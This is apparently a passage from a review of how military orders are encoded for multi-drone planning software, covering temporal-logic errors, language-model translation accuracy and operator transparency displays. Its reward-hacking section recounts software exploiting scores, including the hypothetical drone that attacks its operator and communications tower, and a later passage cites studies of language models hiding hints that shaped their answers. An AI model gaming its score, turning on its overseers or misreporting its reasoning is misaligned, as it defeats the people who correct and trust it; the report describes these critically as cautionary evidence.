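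An older experiment, *Meta Preference Learning for Fast User Adaptation in Human-Supervisory Multi-Robot Deployments* (2021), used a task closer to military tasking. Five simulated aircraft searched an earthquake site for victims. After a study with 20 volunteers, the researchers sorted users into "aggressive", "medium" and "reserved" types, and the software adapted the aircraft's movements to them. The adapted team needed fewer corrections. This is useful evidence that people differ and that software can adjust to them, but three types describe a commander only coarsely, and a user may stop correcting a team without being satisfied with it.

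Two systems from 2026 have not yet been tested with users. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns one written instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones in simulation. A planned study would compare it with drawing waypoints by hand, measuring planning time, workload and how often users detect errors. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes software that would compare military plans by their chance of success, expected damage and reliability, and recommend the best. A commander could weight these criteria in many ways, and the paper reports no test of which weighting officers would endorse.

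Shattuck's experiment with company commanders suggests how to run the missing test of whether a planner ranks plans as the commander would. Commanders would state their priorities using the method being tested, and the software would build its formula from them. Each commander would then rank a fresh set of plans before seeing the planner's choice. The set should include hard choices, such as when the aircraft has enough fuel to visit either the bridge or both fords but not all three, because almost any weights give an acceptable plan when it can visit everything. A second officer who had read the same order should also predict the commander's ranking, so that the planner's errors could be compared with the officer's.

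## How much is lost when intent is turned into a specification?

No published study appears to have measured the total loss between what a commander wants and what a vehicle's software receives. Studies of some of the steps in between have found that errors are common. In several tests, people who had studied a formal language still got between a fifth and a half of their formulas wrong. Language models can now write formulas that nearly always pass a syntax check, but many don't mean what the original sentence meant.

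Intent gets lost in four ways. Whoever writes the specification may leave something out or pick the wrong meaning for an ambiguous word. Someone may set a measurable target that differs from the real aim. The person who checks the finished specification may also misunderstand what it allows.

### An order as a formula

Most of the tests use temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at which times. Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a mission as a sequence of moments. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next moment" and U for "until". Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities, such as distance, and explicit time limits, as *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains. An order for one aircraft that takes off at 04:30 might read:

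F[0,90] atBridge ∧ F[0,90] report ∧ G[0,90] (d ≥ 400)

The formula requires the aircraft to be at the bridge at some moment in the 90 minutes after take-off, to send a report at some moment in the same period, and to stay at least 400 metres from the hospital throughout. The numbers in square brackets are minutes after take-off, ∧ means "and", and d is the distance to the hospital in metres. Without the time limits, "eventually report" would allow a report at noon.

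A flight either satisfies such a formula or doesn't, which works well for limits and deadlines. The formula can't express a preference such as "the bridge is the first choice", so an engineer has to put that in the cost function.

### Leaving something out

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested how well people write formulas in LTL. They first had 90 students on a logic course invent and answer questions to find where people were confused. They then gave the most revealing questions to 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 later students who reasoned aloud. The questions were about coloured lights or a robotic locomotive, so nobody needed specialist knowledge. Even so, the 57 students got 47% of their formulas wrong, the researchers 28%, and the 11 later students 47%.

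The most common error was leaving out "always", without which a rule applies only to the first moment. Suppose an engineer wants the aircraft to go to a ford whenever fog covers the bridge, and writes "fog → F atFord", where the arrow means "if … then" and F means "eventually". This formula checks for fog only at take-off. If the air is clear at take-off at 04:30, the flight satisfies the rule even if fog arrives at 05:20 and the aircraft ignores it. The engineer needed "G (fog → F atFord)", where G means "always".

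Some participants also assumed that anything they didn't mention would stay as it was. A formula that requires the camera to be on at 05:00 doesn't require it to be on at 05:01, although a human reader would expect it to stay on.

In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues went on to test a version of LTL for sequences that end, as every flight does. Ordinary LTL assumes that time never ends. The rule "always, send a position report at the next moment" makes sense there, but no flight that ends can satisfy it, because the last moment has no next one. A planner given this rule would find no acceptable plan.

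| Who wrote the formulas | People | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Students on a course that used the finite version, 2023 | 22 | 21% |
| Students on the same course, 2024 | 18 | 25% |
| Researchers at a specialist symposium, and possibly some colleagues | 24 | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students, before any lecture on LTL | 31 | 66% |
| Embedded-systems students, after a lecture on LTL | 24 | 63% |

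The last two groups used ordinary LTL. Greenman and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages across groups, because the questions differed. The symposium researchers, for example, each answered a random selection of questions, for which the organisers had set aside only 15 minutes. The table is better evidence that training doesn't remove the errors than that students outperform specialists.

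A requirement can also be lost because the chosen logic can't express it. LTL describes what happens on a flight, but not what could have happened. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) note in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* that it can't express the requirement that a robot can always reach a certain place. A commander may well want the three aircraft to be able to return home at any point in the mission. In LTL, an engineer can require them to land at base eventually, but an aircraft could meet that requirement by luck after flying for half an hour without enough fuel to turn back. The engineer would have to add a separate rule about fuel or use a different logic.

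In a well-known case of an omitted rule, software from Heron Systems won the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, a simulated air combat contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The software then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot five fights to none. It relied heavily on close-range, head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid human pilots to make because the two aircraft could collide.

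The simulation had no such rule, so the software did not cheat, although people sometimes say it did. Whether the omission was a mistake depends on what the software was for. A pilot in a real war might take the same shot, but a training partner who flew that way would soon kill somebody. Similarly, if developers train the river aircraft's software in a simulator without villagers, nothing will penalize it for flying low over the banks.

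In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude described an Air Force experiment in which software proposed courses of action much faster than human staff could. He said that not all of them were completely viable. The errors could be subtle, such as choosing a sensor that didn't suit the weather. The equivalent error at the river would be sending an aircraft with an ordinary camera to a bridge in fog because nobody had specified that such cameras work poorly in fog.

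### Picking the wrong meaning

Turning an English sentence into a formula can force a choice between two reasonable meanings. When Greenman and colleagues asked students for a formula for "Blue will turn on", they meant that the blue light is on now or at some later time. Several students instead wrote, also reasonably, that the light is off now and comes on later. If the river order is "report when the bridge comes into view", the second reading requires the bridge to be out of view first, so an aircraft whose camera shows the bridge from the start might never report.

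"Until" causes more trouble because "A until B" in LTL requires B to happen eventually. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud missed this when they translated formulas into English. Suppose the commander tells an aircraft to stay south of the river until the artillery stops firing. Under LTL's "until", a flight satisfies the order only if the guns stop. The planner doesn't control the guns, so it may find no plan that is guaranteed to satisfy the order. A weaker version of "until" lets the aircraft stay south for the whole mission if the firing continues, which is almost certainly what the commander meant.

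Regulations contain many words like this. The Rules of the Air, which tell pilots in Britain how to behave in flight, run to some 15,000 words. Sogokon and colleagues describe an attempt by Webster and other researchers to prove that an uncrewed aircraft's control software obeys them. The team selected three passages:

- Two aircraft that approach head-on, with a danger of collision, must each turn right.
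- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi on an aerodrome without permission.

The three passages, as Sogokon and colleagues quote them, total about 55 words, less than 0.5% of the document. Webster's team wrote them in temporal logic and tested a simplified model of the aircraft against them using a model checker, a program that searches every possible behaviour of a system. The proof applies to the real aircraft only if the formulas match the rules and the model matches the aircraft. Sogokon and colleagues don't think formalising the whole document would be practical, partly because some passages have several interpretations.

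Even those 55 words leave a lot to decide, such as how many kilometres "near" covers and what counts as a danger of collision. The first two passages can also conflict. If two aircraft meet head-on beside an aerodrome, one passage requires them to turn right and the other requires them to turn left. A pilot would avoid the collision without having to deliberate, but software needs a rule for which passage takes precedence.

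Road rules have the same problem. German law says that an overtaking driver must not endanger anyone behind, and researchers who formalised it had to define "endanger" themselves. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) quotes the British Highway Code's advice to move back to the left after overtaking "as soon as you can but do not cut in". Driving instructors spend much of their time explaining special cases like this one, and driving tests check that learners interpret them the same way.

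None of this work produced an error rate, because there was no agreed correct answer to compare the formulas with. In the river order, "Keep clear of the hospital" became a 400-metre circle. Whether that distance is right depends on why the commander wanted the aircraft kept away. If the reason was to spare the patients the noise, 400 metres may be too little.

### Translation by language models

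Many researchers now have language models write the formulas. Their results are easy to misread because a formula can be well formed and still be wrong. Suppose the commander needs an answer about the bridge or either ford, but the model writes a goal that requires answers about all three. The planning software will accept the goal and may find a plan, but the plan could take the whole hour by collecting answers the commander doesn't need.

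*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a gap between form and meaning when models write PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. On the Planetarium benchmark, more than 96% of the models' output was well formed, but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trained a model on more than 200,000 requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace and robotics. The model writes an intermediate text with words such as "always" and "until", which an ordinary program converts into linear temporal logic (LTL). Another program rejects formulas that no behaviour could satisfy or that every behaviour would satisfy. In tests, 86% of the formulas passed this check, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula.

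*LTLGuard* (2026) describes tools that help small models by forcing their output to follow the grammar of LTL and showing them similar examples. The table gives results with these tools for the weakest and strongest of the four models.

| Test | Passed a check of form | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Planetarium, in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* | over 96% | 25–34% |
| Thirteen fields, Quansah and Bonnah | 86% | 28% |
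| Mistral-7B, in *LTLGuard* | 93% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, in *LTLGuard* | nearly all | 79% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because each test used its own sentences and checks. Strict scoring also makes some results look worse than they are. Two formulas count as equivalent only if they give the same result for every possible sequence of events, so a formula that differs from the reference in one absurd case scores zero. A model can also score zero for a reasonable reading that the reference's author didn't intend. Most of these figures come from small or older models, so the best models of 2026 may do a lot better. Quansah and Bonnah, for example, built theirs on Flan-T5-XL, which Google released in 2022.

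The tools made Mistral-7B much more useful, but they also made validity a worse sign of correctness. Without them, only 10% of its formulas were valid and 7% were correct, so about seven in ten valid formulas were correct. With them, 93% were valid and 38.5% were correct, which is about four in ten of the valid ones. An officer who would previously have seen an error message would now often see a valid formula with the wrong meaning.

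English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, split translation into three steps to find where it fails: finding the phrases that describe actions or conditions, building the formula around them, and tying each phrase to an actual object or place. Existing systems did the first two reliably but struggled with the third, and accuracy dropped severely when the test included it. Earlier tests had mostly left it out, which helps explain why some papers report accuracies above 90%.

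Matching each place named in a military order to the right coordinates is essential. A model may correctly translate the logic of "never enter the closed area before inspecting the upstream ford" but attach "upstream ford" to the coordinates of the downstream one, which would send the aircraft to the wrong place.

The test sentences are very different from military orders. English and colleagues built theirs from 43 templates, filled with actions and objects from a warehouse, a set of traffic lights and a search-and-rescue scene. The rescue scene is closest to the river mission, because its robot must deliver aid and avoid hazards such as a gas leak. But each item is a single, rather stilted sentence, and its actions and objects come from a fixed list. A real order spreads its content over several paragraphs and a map, refers to other orders, and includes a purpose and priorities. A model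 could do very well on these sentences and still miss a closed area that appears only on the map.

### Aiming at a stand-in

Planners and learning software need something to measure, and the measure is rarely exactly what the commander wants. Under the river order, a crossing counts as answered once the software is at least 90% sure. If developers trained the software by rewarding it for each answered crossing, it could score higher by becoming overconfident than by taking better pictures. Researchers use the terms reward exploitation and reward hacking for cases where software scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Planners that search for the best plan without learning can fail in the same way, for example when two fords outscore the bridge that the commander wanted first.

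Quansah and Bonnah's training method shows that rewarding a stand-in for correct meaning isn't always harmful. Part of the training rewards the model for formulas that the converter can read, that pass the logical check and that need little repair. This reward doesn't measure whether a formula matches the original sentence, so a model could get it every time by writing "eventually report", whatever the sentence said. But leaving this stage out cut the share of correct formulas by over 30% in relative terms. The model had already learned from examples with correct answers, which probably kept it from drifting towards empty formulas.

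A clear case of exploitation in a military setting is much older. In the 1990s, the Swedish researcher Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design controllers for an arresting system, which stops a landing aircraft with a cable. Some controllers braked so hard that the force exceeded the largest number the simulator could handle. The simulator recorded the force as zero, so controllers that could have torn a real aircraft apart got a perfect score.

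The best-known military story of this kind describes a simulation that never took place. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. In the story, the drone killed its operator for forbidding some of the attacks. When its designers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment the Air Force had never simulated, though he still considered the outcome plausible. The story illustrates how a badly chosen score could go wrong, but it is not evidence of how often that happens.

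### Misreading the finished rule

A person who reads the specification before launch might catch all of these errors. Many engineers recommend formal logic partly because they believe people can read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann tested that belief at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023). They first looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's own authors.

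In the experiment, 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, judged STL specifications for a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and a specification for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. The specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

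Participants correctly judged whether a specification was valid 45% of the time on average (standard deviation 20 percentage points). Half of the specifications were valid, so approving every one without reading it would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were right more often than not about the valid ones but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose.

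Participants did not answer significantly better with the English text or the tree than with the formula, although they preferred the text. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right, so their confidence would be of very little use to a commander in judging whether their answers were correct.

The river formula contains an error of the kind that people missed. It requires the aircraft to reach the bridge within 90 minutes and to send a report within 90 minutes, but it doesn't require the visit to come first. An aircraft could report at 04:31, reach the bridge at 05:50 and still satisfy the formula. Someone who pictures only a sensible flight will approve the formula, because that flight satisfies it. To find the error, they have to look for a flight that satisfies the formula but not the commander's intent.

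*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, tried to make people check specifications by drawing example routes. In a similar game, 55 participants each judged ten specifications, this time with only two possible answers, approve or reject. Two groups had to draw routes before answering. They needed three winning routes that satisfied the specification to approve it, or one losing route to reject it. One of these groups also had software that blocked any route that broke the specification.

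| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Guessing would have produced 50% accuracy, and the figures leave out eight people who gave up. The groups that drew routes spent nearly twice as long on the task for little or no gain. In the group without feedback, about a third of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate.

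Drawing routes may even have misled some participants. When a specification was faulty, those who wrongly approved it were more likely than the others to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood it well enough to find three good routes, but missed the bad route it also allowed. Hurley and colleagues suggest having software search for such routes and show them to the person checking the specification.

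People did better at the easier task of translating a formula into English. In the first study by Greenman and colleagues, between 15% and 24% of these translations were wrong, depending on the group. An officer may therefore be able to say what a rule means without seeing what it allows.

Both game experiments may have been harder for participants than a real check would be. Most participants were new to the notation, none had worked with the system before, and a mistake lost them a dollar or two. Siu and colleagues don't treat their result as an estimate of trained people's accuracy in checking real robots. But the games also had a clear definition of winning and opponents that never moved, while the river has fog, villagers and a commander whose intent nobody has fully written down.

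### Comparing the losses with human misunderstanding

These figures can't be compared directly with Shattuck's finding that only 34% of company commanders' responses matched their superior's intent. Shattuck tested how officers responded to surprises. The translation tests contain no surprises and compare a formula with a reference formula, while the game experiments test whether a stranger can predict every consequence of a rule. A person or program could be excellent at one of these tasks and poor at another.

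The two studies also differ in who took part and how easily they could guess correctly. Shattuck's officers knew the superior who wrote their order. The game players were mostly members of the public who had an hour or less. They could score 50% by guessing or by approving everything, whereas an officer responding to a surprise has no list of answers to guess from.

The measured error rate also depends on how much is scored at once. Shattuck scored whole decisions, while most translation tests score single sentences. If an order contains ten rules and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. That is almost the same as Shattuck's figure, but many of the faulty orders would cause no trouble on a given mission, because a wrong rule about fog, for example, has no effect in clear weather. Other errors, such as a wrong rule about the hospital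 airspace, could spoil the mission early on.

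## How can a commander check what the machine understood before it acts?

If the software has misunderstood a rule about fog, its plan for a clear day can still look sensible, and a commander can approve it without noticing the mistake. Armies have the same problem with people, so they have subordinates explain how they understand their orders before an operation starts. These methods have technical counterparts, but researchers have mostly tested one, a display of the software's plan and the reasons for it. The display usually helped operators accept good plans, but it helped them reject bad ones only in some experiments.

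### Confirmation briefs, backbriefs and rehearsals

In the American forces, a subordinate gives a confirmation brief straight after receiving an order, so that the commander can check that they understood it. The subordinate explains their understanding of the commander's intent, their own task and its purpose, and how their mission fits with those of other units. Later, once they have a plan, they give a backbrief explaining how they intend to carry out the mission.

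An officer can pass one test and fail the other. Someone who knows why the villagers need a crossing may still plan a flight that runs out of fuel, and someone with an excellent plan for photographing the bridge may not have grasped that a ford would do. In practice, the two briefs overlap. *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a Marine Corps University training module, says the commander also uses the confirmation brief to learn how subordinates mean to do the job and to find gaps in the plan.

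A rehearsal tests understanding and method together. Subordinates move their forces across a model of the terrain while an intelligence officer plays the enemy, according to *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), which takes its list of methods from Shattuck. *Backbriefs*, an appendix to an older U.S. Army manual, warns that backbriefs reveal fewer problems than hands-on rehearsals and that, regrettably, many units do only backbriefs.

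Fawley (2025), in *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose*, writes that the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment runs more than 24 large rehearsals a year and considers them the most important part of preparing an operation, partly because a rehearsal can make up for an incomplete or rushed order. This is the judgement of experienced trainers, not a measurement. The measured results from Shattuck's experiment are discouraging. His company commanders had all briefed their plans back beforehand, but the test presented events that broke those plans, and their superiors rejected 15 of the 32 responses.

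### What each would require of a machine

To give a confirmation brief, software would have to restate the order before the planner runs. Holder draws on research by the psychologist Herbert Clark and colleagues into how people in conversation show they have understood each other. A listener can acknowledge a remark, repeat it word for word or paraphrase it.

An acknowledgement from a machine shows only that a message arrived, although people do get confused when a spoken-dialogue system fails to give one. Word-for-word repetition shows that the speech recogniser heard correctly. A paraphrase is better evidence when it comes from a person, who has to work from what they understood. But a language model can paraphrase the commander's sentence without using the specification at all. Suppose the engineer has given a report on the bridge 10 points and a report on each ford 6, the weights that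 earlier put two fords ahead of the bridge:

| What the software restates | Result |
|---|---|
| The commander's sentence | "The bridge is the top priority, followed by the two fords." |
| The specification | "A report on the bridge scores 10 and a report on each ford scores 6. Both fords together outrank the bridge." |

Both are fluent, but only the restatement of the specification exposes the error. An ordinary program can produce it from prepared sentences, so the commander does not have to read formulas that even trained people misjudge. It should also include values that nobody stated, such as the 400-metre circle around the hospital and the 90% certainty required for an answer. If the planner does not use part of the order, as may happen with the purpose, the restatement should make that clear.

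A human subordinate would also explain how the mission fits with other units' missions. Software can do the same only if the order includes facts such as which headquarters will move the villagers once the report arrives and when the artillery expects to fire.

In a 2007 experiment by Winner and colleagues, which Holder describes, some participants received an intent statement that prescribed particular courses of action, and others received one that listed priorities, such as risk and cost, for choosing between them. Those given priorities interpreted the intent more consistently and adapted better. If the same holds for machines, this suggests that the software's restatement of its task should first explain how it will trade one priority against another, which would be more useful to the commander than a list of routes.

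For a backbrief, the software needs to present a plan with its timing and reasons. Developers should probably still put a confirmation brief before it, even though planning takes only seconds, because a plausible plan makes it harder to notice that the order behind it is wrong.

A rehearsal has to run the real flight software in a simulator while a person adds fog, jams the radio or removes an aircraft. An animation of the planned routes isn't enough because it doesn't show how the aircraft would react to these changes. The simulator also has to include whatever the commander is worried about, such as villagers.

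All this takes time, and Holder warns that preparing a robot could demand so much work from people that it cancels out the benefit.

### A preview that looks right

Keep the weights of 10 and 6, and suppose each aircraft has enough fuel to inspect either the bridge or both fords. At 04:15 the commander sees this preview:

| Aircraft | Take-off | Arrives | Inspects | Reports by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
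| 1 | 04:30 | 05:20 | Bridge | 05:35 |
| 2 | 04:30 | 05:20 | Upstream ford | 05:30 |
| 3 | 04:30 | 05:25 | Downstream ford | 05:40 |

All three routes stay outside the closed areas, every report arrives before 06:00, and one aircraft is assigned only to the bridge, so the commander has no reason to object. But the weights had almost no influence on this plan because three aircraft can cover everything. Even weights that put the bridge last would have produced the same preview.

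The commander might ask what happens if one aircraft fails to take off. One of the other two would inspect the bridge and the other both fords, which is still what the commander wants. The commander would expose the error by asking where the last aircraft would go if two were lost. The planner would send it to the fords, because they score 12 and the bridge scores 10. Good test questions cover cases with too little fuel, too little time or too few aircraft to meet all the commander's priorities.

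The planner that answers the question must be the one that will control the flight. An auction that takes the largest single gain first would send the last aircraft to the bridge even with the wrong weights. The commander would get the right destination and could discover the error only by also asking for the scores.

The commander can test other parts of the order with other questions, such as what an aircraft will do if it finds the bridge down. If the software's answer is that the aircraft will fly home, someone has probably encoded the collapse as a failed inspection.

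Asking what happens if the radio link is lost can show the commander a problem that isn't obvious from the timetable. The flight to the river takes 50 minutes, so an aircraft that arrives at 05:20 and turns round at once can't bring its pictures home before 06:10. The commander gets the report in time only if the link comes back or another aircraft can relay it.

Software can run many such questions. Suppose each of the three aircraft is either available or not, each of the three crossings is either clear or in fog, the radio either works or fails, and jamming either closes the gap between the two closed areas or doesn't. That makes 8 × 8 × 2 × 2 = 256 cases, which the software could work through in a little over four minutes at one second each.

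No commander would look at 256 previews, so the software should pick out the cases where an aircraft could have inspected the bridge but went elsewhere. This method covers far more conditions than one preview does, but only those that somebody thought to vary, so a crowd of villagers on the bank still wouldn't appear.

### Asking why the software rejected another plan

A preview can also show some of the plans that the software turned down:

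| Rejected plan | Reason |
|---|---|
| Aircraft 2 flies straight to the upstream ford and saves four minutes | Enters the hospital airspace, which no plan may do |
| Aircraft 1 waits for better light and inspects the bridge at 05:55 | The report would arrive after 06:00 |
| All three aircraft inspect the bridge | Permitted, but scores 10 instead of 22 |

The reasons can expose a wrongly encoded limit. If the reason beside the direct route were "penalty of 3", the commander would learn that somebody had entered avoiding the hospital airspace as a preference instead of a limit. The preview of the chosen plan might never show this, because on most missions the aircraft would have no reason to cross that airspace.

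Planning software rejects too many plans to list, so the commander needs a way to ask about a particular one. In a contrastive question, the commander asks why the software chose this plan instead of that one. In 2021, Benjamin Krarup and colleagues described software that answers such questions by adding the user's alternative to the problem as a constraint and planning again, so that the user can compare the two results.

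Suppose the commander asks why aircraft 2 doesn't inspect the bridge as well as its ford. When the planner is required to include the bridge, it may find that every route exceeds the aircraft's fuel. If it can find a route once the fuel limit is removed, fuel was the reason. If it finds a permitted route with a lower score, the commander can see what the extra visit would sacrifice, and may decide that the scoring formula undervalues that visit.

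However, a planner that stops searching once it finds a good plan may never have evaluated the alternative, in which case listing it as "rejected" would be false. If the commander questions the plan and the planner runs again with the alternative forced in, it may even find a better plan.

### Three levels of transparency

Agent transparency is how far an interface shows a machine's goals, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what such an interface should contain. They based it partly on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. Bhaskara (2017) explains the model's three levels in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for the Australian defence department.

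| Level | What the display shows | Example at the river |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Aircraft 1 will reach the bridge at 05:20 |
| 2 | Reasons, including constraints and trade-offs | The route goes round the hospital airspace; a bridge report scores 10 and a ford report 6 |
| 3 | Predicted results, chances of success and uncertainty | An answer by 05:35 is likely, but fog could delay it |

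Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its predicted result, without the reasons. Bhaskara notes that nobody had tested this. Leaving out the reasons would save reading, but a commander would then miss the wrong weights at the river, because they appear in the reasons.

### Experiments with operators

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. In three missions of every block, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made Plan A the wrong choice, and participants had to catch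 the error.

The basic display showed only the plans. A fuller one added the reasons, in text and in a graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest also showed uncertainty, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Bhaskara gives the results for the two fuller displays and their improvements over the basic one, from which the top row follows:

| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong |
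|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Choosing Plan A every time would have been right in five missions out of eight, or 63%. At the rates in the table, participants chose correctly in about 68% of missions with the basic display and 86% with the fullest. Even with the fullest display, they accepted about one wrong plan in five. Compared with the basic display, the fullest also raised their trust in the software's choices without increasing their workload or response time.

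The reasons on the screen were always accurate, even when the plan was wrong, so the experiment is good evidence about accurate explanations but did not test misleading ones.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, compared a similar set of displays while participants defended a base with a team of different vehicles. With the fuller displays, participants performed better, and their trust more closely matched how trustworthy the software was. They did not report significantly more workload, but they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. Fuller displays therefore improved decisions in both experiments but slowed people down only in this one.

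More information can also do harm. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which software suggested route changes for a convoy. Participants accepted fewer bad suggestions when they saw the reason for a change, such as dense fog, but this benefit disappeared when they also saw how old the information was. The age may have confused them because nobody had explained how to interpret it. A river display that dates a fog report at 04:20 should therefore also show how much the fog may have changed by 05:20.

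More recent work is less encouraging about catching errors. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, who chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission. Software gave them advice that was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a relevant factor, such as rain, or miscalculated its effect. The fuller display included a chart of the calculation, so a careful reader could see that a symbol on the map was missing from the chart. Participants had 24 seconds to decide in one experiment and 30 in the other.

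In the first experiment, participants accepted good advice 92% of the time with the fuller display and 88% with the simpler one, but the fuller display didn't make them significantly better at rejecting bad advice. Tatasciore and colleagues then combined the results of six experiments using this kind of task. Overall, the fuller display increased correct acceptance, speed and trust, and reduced workload, but it didn't improve correct rejection. It also made participants more inclined to agree with the software.

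Two differences may explain why Mercado's participants got better at rejecting bad plans and these students didn't. The software in the earlier experiment was wrong more often, which may have kept people suspicious. Its fullest display also described specific uncertainties, such as *It is uncertain how fog will affect speed*, so operators knew what to check, whereas the students had to notice that a symbol was absent. Displaying confidence alone may not be enough. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment with a similar vehicle task, information about the software's confidence didn't improve decisions, although a fuller display did.

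Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose when to see the fuller display, hoping they would read it more carefully. Participants opened it on only 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other, and 33 of the 161 people across both experiments never opened it. They used it more for missions they thought were difficult, but warning them that a mistake would cost them more of their bonus made no significant difference. A commander could easily miss a warning that appears only when they press a button, even on an important mission.

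These participants were students who made one choice at a time. They had about 45 minutes of instruction, plus practice, before the main trials, and were still improving at the end. Experienced officers might read a preview differently. None of these experiments tested whether someone who had given an order could spot that the software had encoded it wrongly.

### Approval by habit

An operator who has approved fifty good previews in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of crews who control ships remotely, distinguishes two mistakes people make when they rely too heavily on automation. They overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm, or they follow its advice when it is wrong. At the river, a commander who sees no warnings in the preview may overlook the weights.

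One possible remedy is to hide the recommendation until the commander has thought about the problem, but withholding it altogether would probably do more harm than good. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found signs that people looked at extra information more closely when they had no recommendation. But the information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it, and recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate.

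A lighter version would ask the commander to predict one thing, such as where the last remaining aircraft will go, before showing the software's answer. Writing the prediction down makes a disagreement hard to overlook. Shattuck's battalion commanders similarly described the response they expected before watching their subordinates' answers.

Another remedy is to plant errors. Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. A preview system could occasionally show a plan with a known fault, such as a missing closed area, and record whether the operator catches it. The software would have to prevent anyone from launching the faulty plan. Planted errors seem better suited to training, because the distraction may outweigh the benefit during a real operation.

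### Too little time

Even a careful operator can run out of time to check plans. Suppose the planner revises its plan twelve times during the ninety-minute mission and each revision takes 30 seconds to check. One group of aircraft then needs six minutes of checking, and an officer supervising ten groups needs an hour. The revisions will also tend to arrive together, because the same fog or jamming affects several groups at once.

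It makes more sense to check the order closely before launch and check less in flight. The commander could approve the priorities, limits and answers to test questions once. During the flight, the software would interrupt the commander only if a new plan dropped a crossing, missed the deadline or needed a limit relaxed. But a commander who got the priorities wrong before launch would have fewer chances to notice the mistake. A late change to the order should trigger the full check again, even when that is inconvenient.

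### Explanations that don't match the computation

Language models make it easy to add a fluent explanation to any plan. If a developer gives a model the order and the finished routes, it may write that aircraft 1 is going to the bridge because the bridge is the commander's first choice. But in the preview above the weights hardly mattered, and the planner may have given aircraft 1 the bridge only because it had the shortest flight there. Because the model's explanation fits the order, the commander may take it as proof that the software has the priority right.

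Models also give unreliable accounts of their own answers. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models reasoning questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, but their explanations almost never mentioned the suggestion. In a 2025 Anthropic study, when hints influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, it acknowledged them only about a quarter of the time. Both studies used older models, and newer ones may do better. But a model that describes another program's plan has no record of how that program calculated it unless someone supplies one.

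It is safer to derive the explanation from the planner, which can list the limits that affected the route and the score of each alternative it compared. A language model could still turn this into readable English, as long as another program checks that every number and place in the text matches the planner's record.

Anyone can also test a stated reason by changing it and planning again. If aircraft 1 goes to the bridge because of the bridge's priority, giving the bridge the lowest weight should change the assignment. If it doesn't, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. An unchanged plan doesn't always disprove the stated reason, because two reasons may each be enough to produce the same plan. For example, the hospital airspace and a hill might each force the aircraft onto the same detour, so removing one wouldn't change the route.

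An explanation can describe the machine's calculation accurately even when the plan is wrong. For example, "Both fords score 12 and the bridge scores 10" accurately explains why the last aircraft would skip the bridge. The explanation helps only if someone compares it with what the commander wants.

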